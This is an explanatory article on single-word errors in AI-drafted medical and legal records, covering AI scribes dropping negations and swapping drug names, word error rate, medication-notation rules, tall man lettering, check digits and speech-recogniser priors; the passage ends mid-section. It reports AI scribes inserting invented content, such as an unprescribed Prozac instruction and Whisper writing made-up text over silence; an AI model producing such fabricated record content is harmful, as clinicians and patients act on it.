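# Single-word errors in medical and legal documents drafted by AI: how they arise, pass review and spread

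## What a single-token error is and how a draft becomes a record

A single-token error is a mistake that can be fixed by changing, adding or removing one word, number, unit or name. Typists, dictation software and tired doctors have long made them. They matter more now that people in medicine and law leave much of their first drafting to software. Speech recognisers turn sound into text, and language models write by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The sentences usually read well even when an important word is wrong. The draft becomes a record when someone signs it, and other people then act on it.

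In a case from England made public at the end of August 2026, a patient received a diagnosis of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some related conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) had dropped the word "null". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes the case, summarising a Guardian report of 31 August on a warning by the statutory patient watchdog.

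Healthwatch England's own report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), includes an account from a patient who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, pointed it out and was told it was a typo. The patient does not name the condition, so this may or may not be the same case. In several of the 44 accounts the watchdog collected, patients spotted errors that a health professional had missed. These accounts are enough to establish that such errors get through, but not to estimate how often, because they came from people who chose to send them in. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

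### Wrong words, missing words and extra words

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. "No" is normally one token, while a model may split "demyelination" into several. A single-token error is one that can be fixed by replacing one word, however many tokens that word contains. For example, a note that has "demyelination" where the doctor said "dehydration" contains one such error.

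The repair has to make the text match its source, which may be the recording of the consultation, the laboratory result, the doctor's order or the judgment that a brief quotes. A text can differ from its source by one word in three ways.

| | In a clinic | In a law office |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (a wrong word) | "hydralazine 25 mg" becomes "hydroxyzine 25 mg" | "the lessor shall insure the building" becomes "the lessee shall insure the building" |
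| Deletion (a missing word) | "null demyelination" becomes "demyelination" | "the supplier shall not assign this agreement" becomes "the supplier shall assign this agreement" |
| Insertion (an extra word) | "she did take the warfarin" becomes "she did not take the warfarin" | "within 30 days of notice" becomes "within 30 business days of notice" |

Apart from "null demyelination", these examples are hypothetical, but two of the medical ones resemble reported errors. Confusing hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, is similar to an error in the watchdog's warning, in which a scribe swapped a prescribed drug for another with a similar name. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) mentions complaints from clinicians that scribes confuse "did" with "did not".

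AI drafts also contain errors larger than a single word. The Next Web describes a summary in which a doctor told a patient to continue their Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed the drug nor discussed it. This is an invented passage, because nothing in the consultation corresponds to the sentence and the only way to correct it is to delete it. If the doctor had said "continue your propranolol", the error would have been a substitution. Other drafts have long omissions. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient complained of typing information into an AI triage system and finding, several times, that the GP had apparently never seen it.

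The Next Web says of the whole collection that "nobody here was misled by a hallucinated fact". That fits the lost "null" and the swapped drug, but the Prozac line is hard to describe as anything other than a hallucinated fact.

The distinction affects how easily a reviewer can catch a mistake. A doctor who remembers the consultation has a fair chance of noticing the mention of Prozac, because the subject never came up. Remembering which topics were discussed won't reveal the demyelination error, because demyelination was discussed and the sentence is in the right place. Most published counts of errors in AI-drafted notes combine all these failures, so they rarely show how many were single-word errors.

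### Word error rate and what it misses

Engineers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate. They line up the software's transcript with a correct one, in whatever way needs the fewest changes, and count the substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*). Then they divide by *N*, the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

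Extra words add to the top of the fraction and not to the bottom, so a really bad transcript can score above 100%.

Every word has the same weight in this sum. Suppose a doctor says "She will take the tablets with food twice a day", and the transcript loses "the". The doctor goes on, "The MRI scan of her brain showed no new lesions", and the transcript loses "no". Each sentence has ten words and one deletion:

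$$\frac{0 + 1 + 0}{10} = 10\%$$

Any reader would correct the first error without noticing it, but the second falsely adds new brain lesions to the patient's record in a sentence that is still grammatical.

Longer texts make the problem worse. If the recogniser gets a 1,000-word consultation right except for that one "no", its word error rate is 0.1%, which looks superb. A transcript of the same consultation that lacks thirty "ums" scores 3% and harms nobody. (Evaluators often strip out hesitations and standardise spellings before they score, which removes some of this noise but does nothing about the "no".)

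Word error rate also requires a correct version to compare against, word for word. A transcript has one, but two doctors could write equally good notes of one consultation that share few sentences, and the same is true of legal memos. Researchers who study notes therefore tend to have clinicians read them and count clinically significant errors, meaning errors that could plausibly change a patient's care. This count reflects how serious the lost "no" is, but it depends on the reviewers' judgement and on their noticing that the word is missing.

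### From the source to an action

A wrong word does its damage some way downstream of where it arose. The route is much the same in both professions.

| Step | Clinic | Law office |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Patient and clinician talk, often about test results and earlier records | A client interview, dictation or hearing; or contracts, statutes and judgments |
| Transcript | A speech recogniser turns the talk into text | A speech recogniser or court reporter does so; written sources skip this step |
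| Draft | A language model writes the note, referral or letter | A language model writes the letter, memo, brief or contract |
| Review | The clinician who held the consultation reads the draft | The lawyer who asked for the draft reads it, sometimes followed by a supervisor |
| Signed record | The clinician files the note and sends the letter | The lawyer files or sends the document, or the parties sign it |
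| Later reader | Another doctor, a pharmacist, the patient, or software that summarises the chart | A judge, the other side's lawyer, a counterparty, the client |
| Action | A prescription, a test, an operation, or a decision to do nothing | A ruling, a payment, a missed deadline, a lawsuit |

In a clinic, the same product produces both the transcript and the draft. Derksen and colleagues describe a scribe that captures the doctor's and the patient's speech and converts it directly into notes and letters. Normally nobody reads the transcript. A word can be lost when the recogniser transcribes the speech or when the language model condenses the conversation, and the published account of the "null demyelination" case does not establish which step lost "null". Comparing the draft with the transcript would reveal the error only if the model dropped the word. If the recogniser missed it, the word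 would be absent from both, and only the audio or the test result itself would reveal the error.

Review is the only step meant to catch mistakes. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires people who use AI scribes to check notes and letters before anything enters the record, and holds them responsible for its accuracy. In law, Gerrit Beckhaus, a partner at Freshfields, likewise says in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* that a qualified lawyer must remain accountable for the work. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland wants AI output to go through the firm's supervision as well as a check by the person who used the tool.

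In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed British GPs and found that nearly two thirds of those who use AI scribes see 26 or more patients a day. Derksen and colleagues found that users switch the scribe on in 60% of consultations on average. At that rate, a GP who sees 26 patients has roughly sixteen drafts to check in a working day. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 41% of users correct nearly all their drafts, while 16% correct a tenth of them or fewer. Some of that difference may reflect better drafts, and some may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less than one otherwise would.

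A draft becomes the record when the clinician signs it. Before signing, the clinician can compare it with a fresh memory of the conversation. The next doctor was not in the room and has little reason to doubt a plain statement in the record. The next reader may also be a language model. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. If a chart wrongly contains "demyelination", a model that summarises it will most likely repeat the error.

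Patients may also read the record later, and they have the advantage of having been at the appointment, but they need to know that there is something to check. Of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch England's poll with an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of any AI scribe. Many of those appointments will not have involved one, but in others nobody told the patient it was being used.

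Some drafts lead almost directly to action. When Derksen and colleagues asked GPs what they used scribes for, 28% of the current users who answered mentioned letters, referrals or messages, and 4% mentioned help with prescriptions.

### How widely doctors and lawyers use AI drafting

Estimates of how many British GPs use an AI scribe differ by a factor of about three. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found 40% using one. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,003 in August 2025 and found 14%, with another 39% intending to start soon. Recruitment might explain the gap, which is too large to have arisen in a month or so. Neither team drew a random sample. The higher figure comes from a market research panel that was younger and more male than the profession. Weighting the answers by sex and role changed the result only slightly, to 43%, but a patient adviser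 to the study worried that the survey would attract GPs who favoured scribes. The lower figure comes from a regular monthly survey on a doctors' website, which seems somewhat less prone to that bias but probably also over-represents doctors who are comfortable online. Both surveys are more than a year old. The NHS has since pressed its organisations to introduce scribes "at pace", and The Next Web counts 27 products in use across the health service in England.

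US adoption figures for AI scribes depend on whether one counts hospitals or doctors. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed an AI scribe or was installing one. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports 68% adoption of AI note-taking among the health systems in a later survey. The Epic study counts a hospital as an adopter even if few of its doctors use the scribe, and surveys of individual physicians show much lower adoption. The American Medical Association found that 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in early 2026, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Doximity, a company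 that sells software to doctors, found that 29% used scribes and similar listening tools, up from 20% less than a year earlier.

Lawyers report more use of AI in general, but the headline figures count any use, from running a search to producing a finished contract. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on answers from more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, reports 94% adoption among 543 British legal professionals. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of American law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that creating documents is among the four most common purposes.

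Two surveys asked specifically about drafting. Thomson Reuters, also a vendor, found in its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) that 59% of the legal professionals who use generative AI draft briefs or memos with it, 55% draft correspondence and 49% draft contracts. The National Association for Law Placement and its foundation, which do not sell such tools, polled 409 lawyers who had graduated from Canadian law schools in 2022. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that 54% used AI regularly and that 41% of the AI users in law firms drafted documents with it. All these surveys count lawyers, not documents, so the share of contracts and court filings that began as an AI draft remains unknown.

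## Negations, doses, units and names: what one word changes and the notation rules that protect it

Doctors and pharmacists had a good idea of which words are dangerous long before software drafted notes: negations, numbers, units, frequencies, drug names, and "left" and "right". People act on these words more or less directly. A nurse draws up the written dose, a pharmacist takes the named drug off the shelf, and a surgeon cuts on the stated side.

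The best-known rules for writing these words safely come from two American organisations. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) collects reports of medication errors and publishes an eight-page list of abbreviations, symbols and ways of writing doses that people have misread (ISMP, 2024). The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has a much shorter "Do Not Use" list. The Commission issued an alert about abbreviations in 2001 and drew up the list in 2004, according to its *Facts About the "Do Not Use" List/Prohibited Abbreviations*.

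Both lists deal mainly with correct orders that people misread. In an AI draft, the order itself may be wrong, even if the reader reads it correctly. A typed "80 units" breaks none of the rules on either list, even if the doctor said "8 units". Some of the rules therefore protect AI-drafted text much more than others.

### Negation

Removing "no", "not" or "null" reverses a statement, as it did for the patient whose "null demyelination" became "demyelination". A false finding like this usually leads to action, such as a referral or a scan, and if the scan comes back clear, somebody may wonder why. When a real finding is recorded as absent, there is usually no follow-up to reveal the error. If "she has chest pain on the stairs" becomes "she has no chest pain on the stairs", nobody orders the heart test that would have exposed the mistake.

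ISMP's list includes several common shorthand forms that readers can mistake for a negation or for the opposite of what was meant. Some prescribers write "NoAC" for "new oral anticoagulant", and readers have taken it to mean "no anticoagulant", which could leave a patient without protection from blood clots. Others have read "Na bicarbonate", meaning sodium bicarbonate, as "no bicarbonate". ISMP (2025) repeats that example in its guidelines for electronic text, so evidently typed text can be misread this way too. People confuse ">" and "<" both when reading and when writing. "D/C" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", and patients have come off their medicines too early because somebody mistook a list of discharge medicines for a list of drugs to stop. ISMP recommends writing out the words in all of these cases.

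These entries record reported misreadings, so they can't show how often each one happens. Neither list has a rule for an ordinary "no" that goes missing, and no way of writing the word would help. A writer can still protect the statement by making it twice, so that the two sentences contradict each other if the "no" is lost: "No new lesions. Appearances unchanged since March."

### Decimal points, zeros and units

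A reader who misses the decimal point reads "1.0 mg" as 10 mg and ".5 mg" as 5 mg, and the patient gets ten times the dose. The rules are to write whole numbers without a trailing zero ("1 mg") and decimals below one with a leading zero ("0.5 mg"). Both rules are also on the Joint Commission's list. The Joint Commission allowed trailing zeros in laboratory results, lesion sizes on scans and tube sizes, where they show how precise a measurement is.

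Missing spaces can cause the same errors. ISMP has reports of people reading "propranolol20 mg" as 120 mg, because the last letter of the name looks like a 1, and reading the "m" in "10mg" as one or two zeros. People have also misread large numbers written without commas, taking "100000 units" for 10,000 or 1,000,000.

Children are more exposed to dosing errors than adults. Few medicines come in children's doses, so staff have to calculate each dose and often dilute it. The August 2026 meta-analysis *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* cites estimates that children experience up to three times as many medication errors as adults. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* describes a British review of 81 incidents between 1993 and 2000, which involved at least 1,144 children and killed at least 29, nine of them newborns.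 A wrong dose was the most common error, but the review covered all kinds of medication errors, so it doesn't show how many of those children died because of a misplaced decimal point.

Over five years, staff at one university-affiliated children's hospital filed 6,643 reports about medication safety, and 252 of them, just under 4%, described a tenfold error. That is about one for every 1,600 days that a patient spent in the hospital. Twenty-two of the reports described harm. Morphine was the drug most often involved, and the usual causes were miscalculated doses, badly written decimal points and confusion over zeros. Reporting was voluntary, so the real number was probably higher. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a commentary on these figures, warns that the hospital's computer systems let many tenfold errors through. It recommends software that flags doses outside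 the usual range, and order forms that need only the child's weight.

A wrong unit can multiply a dose by much more than ten. People have misread "µg" (micrograms) as "mg" (milligrams), which multiplies the dose by 1,000. ISMP tells prescribers to write "mcg" instead (British prescribers generally write "micrograms" in full). It also has reports of "ng" (nanograms) being read as "mg", a millionfold error.

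The most notorious unit abbreviation is "U" for "units", which doctors use for insulin among other drugs. A reader may take it for a zero or a 4, so that "4U" becomes 40 or 44. *Integrating Patient Safety Discussions with First-Year Doctor of Pharmacy Students* describes a teaching case in which a badly written "8 u" of insulin looks like 80, and a mix-up between 8 and 80 units has killed at least one patient. Both organisations want "units" written out in full, but they never agreed about "µg". The Joint Commission's *"Do Not Use" List* records that when the organisation asked for comments, more than 80% of respondents supported having a list but were less enthusiastic about making it longer. The organisation left "µg" for annual review, and two decades later it still wasn't on the list.

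### A child's dose, worked through

Take a child who weighs 12 kg and needs intravenous adrenaline during resuscitation. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the dose as 0.1 mL per kilogram of the 1:10,000 solution, and ISMP's list gives the strength of that solution as 0.1 mg per mL. So the dose per kilogram is

$$0.1\ \text{mL/kg} \times 0.1\ \text{mg/mL} = 0.01\ \text{mg/kg}$$

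and the child's total is

$$12\ \text{kg} \times 0.01\ \text{mg/kg} = 0.12\ \text{mg} = 120\ \text{micrograms}$$

| The order | Dose per kg | Volume of the 1:10,000 solution |
|---|---|---|
| "120 micrograms" (correct) | 0.01 mg | 1.2 mL |
| "1.2 mg" (decimal point one place to the right) | 0.1 mg | 12 mL |
| "120 mg" (milligrams instead of micrograms) | 10 mg | 1,200 mL |

The unit error is a hundred times bigger than the decimal error but probably less dangerous here, because a nurse would notice having to draw up more than a litre of adrenaline. An order for 1.2 mg looks much more ordinary, since adults in cardiac arrest usually get 1 mg, and a check that uses adult limits might well let it through.

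Adrenaline also comes in a 1:1,000 solution, which is ten times as strong. If someone draws up the correct 1.2 mL from this solution, the child gets 1.2 mg, and the volume in the syringe looks right. The two ratios differ by one zero, so ISMP advises writing the strength as an amount in a volume, such as "1 mg per 10 mL".

### Daily instead of weekly

People with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis often take a low dose of methotrexate once a week. If "15 mg weekly" is written as "15 mg daily", a patient who follows the instruction takes 105 mg in a week, seven times the intended dose of a drug that can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells. The error is easy to miss because the drug name and the number are correct, and daily is the most common dosing frequency.

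ISMP's list covers many smaller versions of this. Readers have mistaken "Q.D.", every day, for "q.i.d.", four times a day. They have also read "TIW", three times a week, as three times a day, which is another sevenfold overdose. Reading "Q.O.D.", every other day, as daily doubles the dose, and reading it as four times daily multiplies the dose by eight.

Here too the rule is to use whole words, such as "daily", "every other day" or "3 times weekly". Whole words make the writer's meaning clear, but they don't help if the model writes "daily" when the doctor said "weekly". Naming the day of the week would help, because "15 mg daily, on Mondays" makes no sense.

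### Drug names that look or sound alike

If a document names hydroxyzine in place of hydralazine, the patient both takes an antihistamine for no reason and goes without treatment for high blood pressure.

Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter (2015), in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, put wrong-drug errors at about one in a thousand prescriptions dispensed outside hospital and about one in a thousand hospital orders. Most do little harm, but a few are fatal. Other figures differ because they count different things. Pharmacy Times' *Look-alike, Soundalike Drugs* (2026) attributes between 6.2% and 14.7% of all medication errors to drugs that look or sound alike, including those with similar packaging. In *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, pharmacies cited similar names as a factor in 21% of 19,550 reported errors. Many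 of those involved the right drug in the wrong strength or with the wrong ending, such as "forte" or "comp". Patients caught half of the Finnish errors and pharmacy staff caught 30%.

Electronic prescribing can also lead staff to choose the wrong drug name. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of 'look-alike sound-alike' medication errors?* describes a doctor who confirmed in court that they had picked the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. It also covers a British safety alert of November 2025 about staff who record a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine. Penicillamine is chemically related to penicillin but is not an antibiotic, and it is used for conditions such as Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. It comes just above penicillin in an alphabetical menu. If staff select it by mistake, the patient's record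 doesn't show the penicillin allergy, and the next doctor may prescribe a penicillin that causes a fatal reaction. AI scribes have also swapped similar drug names, which can lead to the same result.

Abbreviated drug names are the easiest part of the problem to fix. "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and ISMP has reports of "MTX", for methotrexate, being read as mitoxantrone, a different cancer drug. Both organisations told hospitals to write out morphine and magnesium, and ISMP wants complete names for all drugs. Complete names can still look alike, so ISMP recommends using capitals to distinguish them.

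### Trials of tall man lettering

Tall man lettering puts the part of a drug name that differs from a similar name into capitals, to draw the reader's eye to it. The cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine, for example, become vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine.

Tall man lettering mostly works in the laboratory. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) found eleven studies of it, ten of them in laboratories. Participants made significantly fewer errors with tall man letters in six of the seven experiments that the review counts. In one study, students saw two names and judged whether they were the same. Forty engineering students got 24.2% wrong with lowercase letters and 8.0% with tall man letters. For forty pharmacy students, the error rates were 9.8% and 4.5%.

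Larger or heavier letters, rather than the mix of cases, may explain much of the effect of tall man lettering. In the same study, bold type without capitals led to fewer errors than tall man letters, with error rates of 5.1% and 3.3% for the two groups. In another experiment, with 144 health professionals, error rates were 22% with lowercase names, 16% with most versions of tall man lettering, and 16% with names entirely in capitals.

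Lambert and colleagues counted 13 laboratory experiments that measured error rates, eight of which showed fewer errors with tall man letters. But in several experiments on tall man lettering, the researchers told participants beforehand what the capitals were for. One team found that the lettering made no difference when participants weren't told its purpose, but worked when a second set of participants was told. Clinicians on a long shift are unlikely to keep that purpose in mind as a volunteer can for half an hour.

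In the one large test in real hospitals, Zhong and colleagues followed 42 American children's hospitals for nine years, before and after tall man lettering came into wide use in 2007. They looked for patients whose orders switched between two similar drug names within a few days. AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* reports that such errors were rare to begin with and did not become rarer.

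Lambert and colleagues had several objections to reading this as proof of failure. The researchers did not know which hospitals had adopted the lettering, when, or for which names. Their method only picked up errors that somebody corrected within four days. And nobody checked the charts, so a patient who had one day of hydroxyzine and then three of hydralazine counted as a probable error even if a doctor had wanted both. (Lambert part-owns two companies that sell software and advice on preventing name confusion.)

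In a more recent simulation, 30 nurses in a Swiss intensive care unit had to pick the right syringe out of ten. They chose wrongly in 8 of 150 attempts with ordinary labels and in 1 of 150 with tall man labels. This task is more realistic than comparing names on a screen, but there were so few errors that a few more or fewer would have changed the result.

ISMP argues that waiting for irrefutable proof undervalues the existing evidence, and that tall man lettering is worth using as one measure among many. Lambert and colleagues reply that even a harmless measure takes up the time of staff who could be doing something that works better. The lettering probably helps a little when someone has to choose between two similar names that are both in view, as on a shelf or a menu, but a finished note contains only one of the names. As Lambert and colleagues also point out, the capitals can only help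 with errors of sight, so they can't help when a speech recogniser mishears a drug name.

### The reason for the drug

Writing the indication, the condition that a drug is meant to treat, on the prescription also protects the name. Any pharmacist would recognize "Hydroxyzine 25 mg for high blood pressure" as an error, whatever the typeface. Lambert and colleagues say of Zhong's data that if a patient receives the wrong drug and nobody corrects it, the only sign of the error is that the drug does not fit any of the patient's problems.

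There is little direct evidence that stating the indication helps pharmacists catch wrong prescriptions. Larmené-Beld and colleagues include one experiment in which older patients, reading labels from two feet away, identified more medicines correctly when the labels had symbols for the indication. This supports the idea only loosely, because the experiment tested whether patients could tell their own medicines apart and not whether pharmacists caught wrong prescriptions. An indication also can't distinguish two similar drugs that treat the same disease, such as vinblastine and vincristine, which both treat some lymphomas.

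### Left and right

If a referral has "left" where the surgeon's examination found the problem on the right, the patient may have an operation on a healthy knee or lose a healthy kidney. Either word is grammatical, and most patients have both knees and both kidneys, so a reader can't detect the error from the sentence alone.

ISMP's list covers left and right only for eyes and ears. In Latin abbreviations, "OD" is the right eye and "AD" the right ear, and readers have mistaken each for the other. "OD" can also stand for "once daily", and patients have had oral liquid medicines put in their eyes as a result. "OJ", for orange juice, has led to similar errors. ISMP recommends writing "right eye" or "left ear" in full.

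Writing words out in full prevents misreading but doesn't protect against naming the wrong side. To catch that error, hospitals rely on several independent records of the side: the scan, the consent form, and a mark the surgeon draws on the skin, ideally while the patient is awake and can object.

### Redundancy

If "8 units" of insulin is written as "80 units", the number alone doesn't reveal the error, because some patients do take 80 units. A misspelling such as "methotrexatr" is easier to catch because it isn't a word, so anyone can see that it is wrong without knowing anything about the patient.

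Engineers would explain the difference between errors in words and errors in numbers by redundancy, which means information beyond the minimum a message needs. Most strings of letters are not words, so a random change to a word usually produces an obvious error, but almost every string of digits is a number, so a randomly changed number usually still looks valid. Errors in "no", "daily" and "left" are like errors in numbers, because changing or removing these words still leaves ordinary English.

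A writer can add the missing redundancy by stating the same fact again in another form:

| Order | Second statement | What a single error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline 120 micrograms | 10 micrograms/kg, weight 12 kg | "1.2 mg (10 micrograms/kg, weight 12 kg)" |
| Insulin 8 units | eight | "80 (eight) units" |
| Methotrexate 15 mg once a week | on Mondays | "15 mg once a day, on Mondays" |
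| Hydralazine 25 mg | for high blood pressure | "hydroxyzine 25 mg for high blood pressure" |

In each case, one wrong word produces a contradiction that a reader can see without having heard the consultation. The contradiction doesn't show which half is wrong, so someone still has to go back to the doctor or the recording. The teaching case on insulin likewise recommends that pharmacists phone the prescriber, and also that they write doses in words and check that a weight-based dose is in a reasonable range.

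If the two statements go wrong independently, they will almost never contain the same error. If each is wrong once in a thousand times, both will be wrong about once in a million, and most of those pairs will still disagree. A small drawback is that two statements offer twice as many places for a mistake, so some alarms will come from an error in the second statement when the first was correct.

In an AI draft, it is difficult to make the second statement of a number independent of the first. If a model mistakes a spoken "8" for "80" and writes "80 (eighty) units", the words repeat the error and make it look more trustworthy. The words are still useful if somebody later miscopies the digits, but they don't help catch the original mistake. A second statement is much more useful if it comes from a separate source, such as a weight from the scales and a dose per kilogram from a reference book.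 ISMP's recommended practices for community pharmacies in 2025–2026 include obtaining the patient's weight and using it to verify weight-based doses.

Even stating the total, weight and dose per kilogram together may not reveal a wrong weight. If someone enters the 12 kg child's weight as 21 kg, software will calculate 210 micrograms of adrenaline, and all three figures will agree. A reader would need another fact, such as the child's age, to suspect the error.

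The same principle applies to packaging. *Investigation of Redundant Visual Patterns to Improve Usability of Labels* proposes distinctive patterns on bottles and ampoules, so that both the name and the container's appearance identify the contents. In legal documents, a company number beside the company's name can similarly serve as a second identifier.

### How a check digit works

Identity numbers often have redundancy built in, in the form of a check digit. This is an extra digit that software calculates from the others. The ten-digit NHS number, which identifies patients in England, is a good example. Take 943 476 5919, a specimen number. The last digit is the check. To test it, multiply the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, and add up the results:

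$$(9\times10)+(4\times9)+(3\times8)+(4\times7)+(7\times6)+(6\times5)+(5\times4)+(9\times3)+(1\times2)=299$$

Dividing 299 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and 11 − 2 = 9, which matches the last digit. (If the subtraction gives 11, the check digit is 0. If it gives 10, the NHS does not use the number.)

Suppose someone types 943 4**1**6 5919, with a 1 in place of the 7. The sum falls by 6 × 6 = 36 to 263, and the remainder is now 10. The last digit should therefore be 1 instead of 9, so the computer can reject the number immediately.

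This check catches any single wrong digit. An error in one of the first nine digits changes the sum by the size of the error, which is between 1 and 9, times a multiplier between 2 and 10. Because 11 is prime and divides neither number, it can't divide their product, so the remainder changes. A wrong last digit doesn't match the calculated one. The check also catches two neighbouring digits that have been swapped, because the swap changes the sum by the difference between them.

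A check digit takes less work than a second statement and needs no medical knowledge, but it catches fewer kinds of error. It can reveal a typing error in a number, but not that a correctly typed number belongs to another patient, which is why the name and date of birth are beside it. A check digit would also do little for doses. If software misheard "8 units" as "80 units" and then calculated a check digit, the digit would match 80. Writing the dose per kilogram as well is clumsier, but it can expose a number that was wrong from the start.

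### Which rules were made for handwriting

ISMP marks the entries on its list that matter mostly in handwriting. They include "cc", "Q.D.", the full stop after "mg", and the symbols "&", "@" and "+", which readers have mistaken for a 2 or a 4. Typing them removes most of the danger. ISMP does not mark its rules about zeros, "U", "µg", spacing, large numbers and abbreviated drug names this way, and it applies them to screens and printed labels as well as paper.

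| Rule | Mostly for handwriting, according to ISMP | What it does for generated text |
|---|---|---|
| "and" and "at" instead of "&" and "@" | Yes | Very little |
| "daily" instead of "Q.D." | Yes | Some good, since a typed "qd" and "qid" still differ by one letter |
| "units" instead of "U" | No | Keeps the unit from running into the number, as in "10U" |
| "0.5 mg" and "1 mg", never ".5 mg" or "1.0 mg" | No | As much as on paper, because people also miss printed points |
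| Complete drug names | No | Saves the next reader, or the next program, from guessing what "MS" stands for |

Until the end of 2025, accredited hospitals had to follow the Joint Commission's list, which covered both electronic and handwritten documents about medication. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) explains that this requirement ended in January 2026. Hospitals must still use standardised terminology, abbreviations and dose designations. In the year to May 2025, Joint Commission inspectors recorded 46 failures to follow the list in ordinary hospitals, more than for any other rule about managing information, so the habits it targeted had persisted.

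A hospital that uses AI scribes still has good reason to keep the list. Having software write "units" and "0.5 mg" every time takes little effort, and software does it more consistently than a tired doctor. But a scribe that follows all these rules can still write "80 units" for "8 units", and the absence of untidy abbreviations may make the reader slightly less suspicious of the number.

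## How speech recognition and language models produce a wrong word

When an AI scribe writes "80 units" for "8 units", the mistake may come from its speech recogniser or from its language model. Both choose words by probability, so when the evidence for the right word is weak, they tend to write a more common one.

### "Fifteen" against "fifty"

In textbook speech recognition, the software scores each candidate word on two things. The acoustic fit is how well the word matches the sound. The prior probability is how likely the word is in that place, going by the surrounding words and ignoring the sound. The software multiplies the two and writes the word with the highest score:

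$$\text{score} = P(\text{sound} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word})$$

Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and a closing door covers the end of "fifteen". With illustrative figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Acoustic fit | Prior | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fifteen" (correct) | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 23% |
| "fifty" | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 77% |

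The sound fits the correct word, "fifteen", slightly better, but "fifty" is still more likely overall, at about 77%. Before the sound is considered, "fifty" is four times as likely, so "fifteen" would have to fit the sound more than four times as well to overtake it, which it probably would in a clear recording.

Using the prior still makes sense. If it is accurate, "fifty" will be right in about 77% of the cases that sound like this one, and a recogniser that ignored the prior would make more mistakes. But the remaining mistakes affect patients with unusual doses, and each one puts a more ordinary dose in the record, which the person checking the note has less reason to question.

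Most advanced recognisers no longer calculate the two numbers separately, as Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Careless Whisper*. A single "end-to-end" neural network takes in the sound and writes the transcript token by token, choosing each token based on both the sound and the words already written. The network still learns which words are common, because it is trained on recordings paired with transcripts, but it has no separate prior that an engineer could inspect or turn down for drug doses. Users can sometimes give it hints. For example, OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, accepts a prompt containing words that it often gets wrong.

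The same arithmetic suggests that negatives and rare drug names are the words most likely to be transcribed wrongly. "No", "not" and the "n't" in "didn't" are short, and people often leave them unstressed. "She can take aspirin" and "she can't take aspirin" may differ by little more than a shortened vowel, so both fit the sound about equally well and the choice depends on the prior. A rare drug name is long enough to hear clearly, but its prior is very low. If a similar-sounding common drug is a hundred times as likely in that sentence, the rare one has to fit the sound more than a hundred times as well to be chosen. The name of a drug released after the network was trained is even more likely to be wrong, because the network has to assemble it from pieces of other words.

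Recognisers also make more errors with speakers whose pronunciation differs from that in the training recordings, because the correct word fits the sound less well. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and others tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Those systems are long out of date. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured a word error rate of 3.5% for Whisper large-v3 on English audiobooks and 31.8% on Malaysian speech. Accent explains only part of that gap, because Malaysian speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence. These error rates cover all words, so they don't show how many doses or negations were wrong.

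### Text written over silence

Zolkepli explains that the part of Whisper that writes the words is a language model trained to produce fluent text, so it writes fluent text even when the sound is weak or absent. Consultations have many moments when nobody is speaking, for example while the doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Koenecke and colleagues made this problem widely known. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper added invented text to the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they contained, for example, violence, made-up relatives or a made-up state of health. They also counted phrases typical of online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!", as harmful because these give the text a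 false authority.

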